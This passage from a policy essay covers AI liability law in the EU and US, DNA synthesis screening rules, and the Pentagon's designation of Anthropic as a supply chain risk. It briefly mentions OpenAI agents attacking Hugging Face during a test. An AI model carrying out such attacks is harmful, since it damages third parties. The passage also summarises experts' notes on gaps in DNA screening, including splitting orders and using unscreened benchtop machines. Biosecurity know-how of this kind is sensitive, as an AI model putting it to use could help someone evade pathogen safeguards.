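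Claimants must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused their loss. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts can order a developer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect, or its connection to the harm, if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or connection is likely. They presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. So if the EU required a limit on agents, a developer that ignored it could lose in court even if no regulator had noticed the violation.

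The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but only individuals can claim, so Hugging Face could not have used it against OpenAI. Developers of free, open-source software are exempt if they supply it outside any commercial activity. A developer can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence could matter a great deal for AI, because even developers don't fully understand how their models behave. If the developer is outside the EU, victims can sue its importer or authorised representative instead, which closes part of the coverage gap.

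A second directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped people who have to prove fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had caused what its system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A business harmed by another company's AI therefore still depends mainly on its contracts and on national law.

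### American lawsuits and bills

In the United States, liability law comes mostly from state courts. Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, writes that many courts have recently applied negligence to apps and algorithms, while makers of physical products often face a stricter standard. The two standards are closer than they sound. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work*, by the policy analyst Dean Ball, points out that since 1998 an influential guide for judges has recommended weighing a product design's risks against its usefulness. That is much like the question in negligence of whether the maker was careful.

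Families have begun asking courts to treat chatbots as products. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of Character's chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her product liability claims over the app's design to go ahead. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether they were liable. The parents of a 16-year-old brought a similar case against OpenAI in August 2025. These lawsuits are about how chatbots respond to vulnerable users, and they offer little guidance on how much money or computing power a developer may let an agent control.

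Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, argues that product liability and tort law (the law of civil wrongs) already apply to AI companies. In the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI*, the law professor Zephyr Teachout objects to people treating OpenAI's claims that it didn't intend the harm, including break-ins, as if they settled the matter. They don't settle a negligence case, since a company can be careless without intending harm.

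Legislators have proposed both to widen developers' liability and to shield them from it.

| Proposal | Effect on lawsuits | What developers must do to get protection |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (US Senate, 2025) | Lets people sue over defective AI systems under federal law | No protection offered |
| RISE Act (US Senate, 2025) | Shields developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors use their systems | Publish technical documentation and keep it up to date |
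| California SB 813 (2025, early version) | Gives certified developers a defence against some injury claims | Obtain a certificate from an approved private body |
| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | Shields frontier developers from claims over very large disasters, unless they acted intentionally or recklessly | Publish safety and transparency reports |

If developers could gain a shield from liability by publishing documents, they would have less reason to restrict their systems. In the earlier example, the $20 billion developer faced an expected loss of $0.2 billion. If it could avoid that loss by publishing a report, it would have even less reason to spend $0.5 billion on a restriction. A safe harbour could instead protect only developers that adopted the restriction. It would then work like the negligence rule, but the protection would still be worth only $0.2 billion to this developer, less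 than the restriction would cost.

### Whether obeying the rules should be enough

OpenAI supported the Illinois bill and Anthropic opposed it. In his November essay, Amodei says companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to exercise reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. He writes that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability", but he also wants regulation because he doesn't think liability alone can ensure safety. Mowshowitz quotes this passage with approval on thezvi.

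Complying with AI laws should not protect a developer from liability, because most of the laws now in force require little beyond testing and reports. If compliance did protect it, a company that released an agent with no spending limit could defend itself by showing that it had filed the required reports on time. Without that protection, a court can still find that a reasonable company would have set a limit.

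His preference for fault-based liability is less helpful to anyone who wants to limit AI systems' power, because under negligence a victim has to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. Human approval of large payments might qualify, but Weil points out that under current law, declining to build the system does not. Negligence can therefore support limits on what an agent does much more easily than limits on how capable it may become. Strict liability at least makes a developer that can pay consider whether to build the system.

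Judges also look at what other companies do, so a developer can defend itself by showing that none of its rivals used a limit either, but judges can reject that defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for losing barges in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but the court said that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt new equipment. After a ruling like that, every owner has a reason to buy a radio, and none loses business by being the only one to pay for it.

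Lawyers disagree about how far courts should go. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until governments have proper regulation. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals most directly with the basic problem, that developers impose risks on other people. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan would keep negligence but add a doctrine from product liability law that lets courts infer a defect from how a product malfunctioned. That would help victims who can't say what went wrong in training.

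In September 2026 senators discussed making reasonable care a federal duty. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that the proposal would have let the Secretary of Commerce ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, without waiting for a victim to sue. Reuters could not determine what would count as reasonable.

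Others want less liability. Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect by making it much more expensive to insure against injury. In Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed Part II*, Ball imagines a man who discovers a spring and sells its water, which makes people intelligent. Ball thinks the business would soon disappear if the seller were liable for everything his customers did with their intelligence.

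Ball's analogy works well when a customer deliberately uses a model to commit fraud, but it works badly for the attack on Hugging Face, because no customer was involved and OpenAI was running the agents in its own test.

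## Government purchasing and funding conditions

A government can also reward companies for adopting a restriction without passing a law or waiting for a lawsuit. It can buy only from suppliers that adopt the restriction, or make it a condition of funding. Suppliers may still refuse, but they then lose the government's business.

Whether suppliers refuse a government's purchasing condition depends on how much they sell to the buyers it covers. Suppose a company sells $10 million of synthetic DNA a year and keeps 20 per cent of its sales as profit. Checking its orders for dangerous sequences would cost $0.3 million and drive away $1 million of private orders, reducing its profit by $0.5 million in total. The government then announces that laboratories it funds may buy only from suppliers that check. If those laboratories buy $4 million of the company's DNA, refusing would cost it $0.8 million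 in profit, so it checks. If they buy only $1 million, refusing would cost it $0.2 million, so it gives up their business. The condition works only if these laboratories buy more than $2.5 million, a quarter of the company's sales.

A supplier with no customers bound by a purchasing condition loses nothing by refusing to comply, and it may pick up the private orders that complying suppliers drive away. The condition therefore always misses suppliers that can manage without the government, as the United States has found with synthetic DNA.

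### What it costs to check a DNA order

Researchers order DNA by sending a company a sequence of nucleotides, the chemical letters that make up genes. In 2002 scientists in New York State reported that they had made infectious poliovirus from pieces of DNA they could buy, without starting from a live virus. This takes skill, but someone with that skill could try to make a deadlier virus.

To prevent this, a supplier can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, an employee looks into the customer and the intended use before the company fills the order. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) names Blue Heron Biotech as one of the first companies to screen voluntarily. In 2006, a less careful supplier sold a 78-nucleotide piece of the smallpox virus to a reporter for The Guardian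 who used an invented company name and the address of a London house.

Gammack writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is expensive for companies that sell DNA, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, while "providers that skip screening may win the order". He gives no figure for the cost. Epstein and colleagues report that human checks were already expensive in the late 2000s, when falling DNA prices left suppliers less money to pay for them.

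Screening adds proportionally more to the cost of cheaper orders. In a hypothetical case, if two in every 100 orders produce a match and each investigation costs $100 in staff time, screening adds an average of $2 per order. That is 1 per cent of the price of a $200 gene but 10 per cent of the price of a $20 fragment. The real difference would probably be larger, because short sequences are more likely to match something dangerous by chance.

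### The consortium and the 36 suppliers that shipped

Gene synthesis suppliers nearly settled on a cheaper form of screening. In 2009, an association founded by German companies was finishing a code under which human experts would examine suspicious matches. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed using only an automatic comparison with a fixed list, which was faster but less thorough. Critics objected, and the two companies withdrew the proposal within months. That November, they and three other companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen both sequences and customers.

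So competition did not lower the written standard to the level of the cheapest proposal. But the consortium can't make other suppliers join, and Gammack, who supports its protocol, calls it "largely an honor system".

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) later tested suppliers by ordering disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. According to Epstein and colleagues, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped the orders, including 12 that belonged to the consortium. The consortium objected to the test. The result is poor evidence of how many suppliers cheat, because a good disguise could also get past a supplier that screened conscientiously. But it shows that a buyer who pays only for "screened" DNA may get little protection unless somebody tests the screening.

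### Federal research money as a lever

A federal advisory board recommended in December 2006 that the government tie research money to the use of suppliers that screen. The government instead published voluntary guidance in 2010. It adopted the board's idea only in April 2024, in the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) from OSTP, the White House's science office. The framework required laboratories that received federal money for life-science research to buy nucleic acids (DNA and RNA) from suppliers that followed its rules.

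Suppliers didn't have to follow the framework, but *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* points out that those that didn't would lose access to "a significant portion of the U.S. market". The framework relied on the threat of this loss to persuade suppliers to comply, as in the example of the $10 million company.

The pressure weakened in 2025. President Trump revoked the Biden order behind the framework in January, and in May he gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. In a letter more than 400 days later, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) was still asking whether a new version existed. Meanwhile, a supplier deciding whether to pay for better screening couldn't know whether its federal customers would need it.

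The replacement for the old U.S. DNA screening framework came on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* compares the two. Two staff members of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, wrote the comparison. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gives the earlier rule on sequence length.

| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
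|---|---|---|
| Who has to buy from approved suppliers | Recipients of federal life-science funding | The same recipients, and those they pass the money to |
| Length of DNA screened | Stretches of 200 nucleotides at first | Orders of 50 nucleotides or more |
| Who checks the screening | Mostly the suppliers themselves | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which also runs test attacks |
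| Benchtop machines that make DNA in the laboratory | Rules on their sale | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised |

The new policy also punishes the buyer. A laboratory that breaks the rule can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. Universities therefore have a strong reason to watch what their researchers order, which saves the government some inspection work. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

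Experts quoted in *Science* welcomed the policy but described several ways around it, according to the Chinese summary *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that someone could order many pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy covers only new benchtop machines, so those already in laboratories can still make anything. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would get the money for its new duties.

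A larger gap is that the policy does not cover companies, privately funded laboratories or individuals. A supplier that serves both markets may decide to screen everyone, perhaps because one procedure is simpler than two, but NTI says it has no obligation to. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening at all. According to the policy's preamble, responsible firms have had to compete against firms that skip safeguards. That disadvantage remains when suppliers compete for orders from private buyers such as start-ups, although the new rule removes it for orders from universities.

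Certification could help a criminal find a careless supplier. Sentinel Bio, a funder of work on biological security, wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) add in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that a bad actor shouldn't be able to tell easily which suppliers might let an order through. But laboratories need to know which suppliers the government has certified, and anyone who knows that can look for uncertified ones.

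### The bills to cover every supplier

Two bills in Congress would replace the funding condition with a uniform mandate. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the first in February 2026. Under it, the Secretary of Commerce would write binding rules for all suppliers selling to American customers, according to Franz's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* (2026). PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists provisions for audits, support for detecting orders that a customer has split between suppliers, and fines of up to $750,000 for a company. Members of the House introduced the second bill on 31 August, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026) shows it in committee.

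NTI wants Congress to merge the two and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. California is considering its own rule, Assembly Bill 1864, but Gammack expects companies to get around state laws easily.

Large American suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids support a federal screening mandate, and they have a commercial reason to. They already pay for screening, so a law would add little to their costs while raising those of rivals that don't screen. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture among the policy's risks. But the suppliers would gain because the law would end the advantage their competitors get by not screening, and the public also wants that advantage to end.

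The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed an open letter for compulsory screening of nucleic acid synthesis, which FAI helped to organise (*In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). Screening makes it harder for someone to turn a model's advice into a pathogen, but other companies would pay for it. The signatures are therefore weak evidence that the signatories would accept an equally strict rule on their own models.

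Hopkins expects American conditions to spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers will want to keep their American customers. The double-hull rule for tankers worked the same way. The effect will be weaker while the condition covers only federally funded buyers, since a foreign supplier can refuse the condition and still sell to American companies without federal funding.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

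A large buyer can also penalise restraint. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. The two sides then disagreed about how the military could use Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes.

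Anthropic refused to give way. In February 2026 Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused the company of endangering national security, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. This meant the military would stop using Claude and defence contractors could not use it in their Pentagon work. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, all federal agencies were also ordered to stop using Anthropic's technology.

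OpenAI quickly reached an agreement with the Pentagon. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, although it said its contract also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. If OpenAI is right about its contract, the two companies' terms were more alike than the Pentagon's treatment of them would suggest. Either way, OpenAI's rival lost a customer over the limits it insisted on, and OpenAI was available to replace it.

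The Pentagon had relied on two legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports her finding that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it, and had no articulable basis to believe that the company would sabotage its model.

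On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing tasks the department considered necessary and permitted by contract. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble. The majority held that the legal question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

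Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk. The Pentagon's spokesman said the ruling completely validated the department's position. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review. The court delayed its decision from taking effect. The ruling covers work for the Pentagon and does not bar other parts of the government from using Claude. Judge Lin's decision remained in force, and the majority in Washington said it did not disagree with her conclusions.

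### Limits on a customer and limits on a system

The dispute was about what a customer may do with a model, whereas a power restriction limits the model itself. Anthropic's ban on surveillance would have left Claude no less powerful. An analyst would have been allowed to use Claude to plan a supply route but not to track citizens, though Claude would have had the same computing power and freedom to act in both cases.

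The ban on fully autonomous weapons is closer to a power restriction, because it would keep a person involved in the decision to fire. But it, too, applied only to one customer's use, and it would not have stopped Claude from acting without approval elsewhere.

The case shows that a buyer can penalise a developer for refusing to remove limits, and the majority's reasoning might extend to limits on power. Katsas noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that prevent it from doing certain tasks. If a developer designed its agents to always stop for a person's approval before taking control of another computer, the Pentagon could argue that this made them unreliable in a cyberattack it had lawfully ordered. Under the majority's approach, the developer's good reasons for the limit would not settle the matter. On Henderson's reading, the developer would be safe as long as it had been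 open about the limit.

A supply chain designation can also cost Anthropic private sales, on top of the contract. A software company that does some work for the Pentagon has to keep Claude out of that work, and it may find it simpler to use another model for everything.

### Federal rules for buying AI

The government briefly proposed to write the Pentagon's position into ordinary AI contracts. On 6 March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many federal agencies use, published a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The clause would have required contractors to give the government an irrevocable licence to use their systems "for any lawful Government purpose". According to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), it would have overridden any other contract terms on AI, including the seller's own conditions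 of sale.

Baker Botts' *GSA’s New AI Clause* concluded that the draft clause would override vendors' safety policies. Its example was a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the veterans' department. The company would have had to certify that the developer of the tool's AI model met every requirement, even though it uses the model on standard terms it can't negotiate.

The March draft would have put every contractor under the same terms, so it was close to a uniform mandate for government suppliers, but it would have worked against restrictions. If every contractor had to permit all lawful uses, no developer could have restricted any of those uses and kept its federal customers.

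In June, GSA issued a revised clause that covers only large language models and deals mainly with protecting government data. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the revision pulls back from the broad licence and would require GSA to give a contractor written notice and a chance to correct a breach before ending the contract for cause. GSA was still asking for comments on this version.

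The March draft also banned foreign AI from GSA contracts, as Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* explains. That ban would limit who can sell AI systems to the government, but not how powerful those systems are. Neither draft of the clause limits what an agent may spend or control, how many copies of itself it may run, or how capable it may become. Federal purchasing rules therefore provide no test yet of whether procurement can spread power restrictions.

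### Whether a purchasing condition could limit AI power

A government could, for example, buy only agents that stop for a person's approval before spending more than $1,000. Developers would probably agree, because they could sell the government a restricted version and everyone else an unrestricted one. A DNA supplier can likewise screen only federally funded orders. Unlike a tanker's double hull, which stays on the ship outside American waters, an approval step can be turned off for private customers at almost no cost.

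To affect the rest of the market, the government would have to apply the condition to the whole company. It could refuse to buy from any developer that sells unrestricted agents to anyone, or that doesn't wait 75 days before using a new model to help design the next. The government would then find it much harder to reach the market share needed for this to work. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth $200 million, which is 1 per cent of the revenue of a developer that takes in $20 billion a year. If profit margins are the same on all its sales, that developer would give up the contract if dropping the restriction raised its other sales by more than 1 per cent.

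The government could also apply the condition to contractors and grant recipients, as it did with DNA. A university with federal funding would then have to buy only from developers that accepted the limit, even for work the government didn't pay for. A developer that refused would lose more sales, but the rule would also restrict many customers who had no say in it. Because the November policy on DNA and the campaign against Anthropic both rested on executive decisions, a developer would have to guess whether the next president would reward or punish the same limit.
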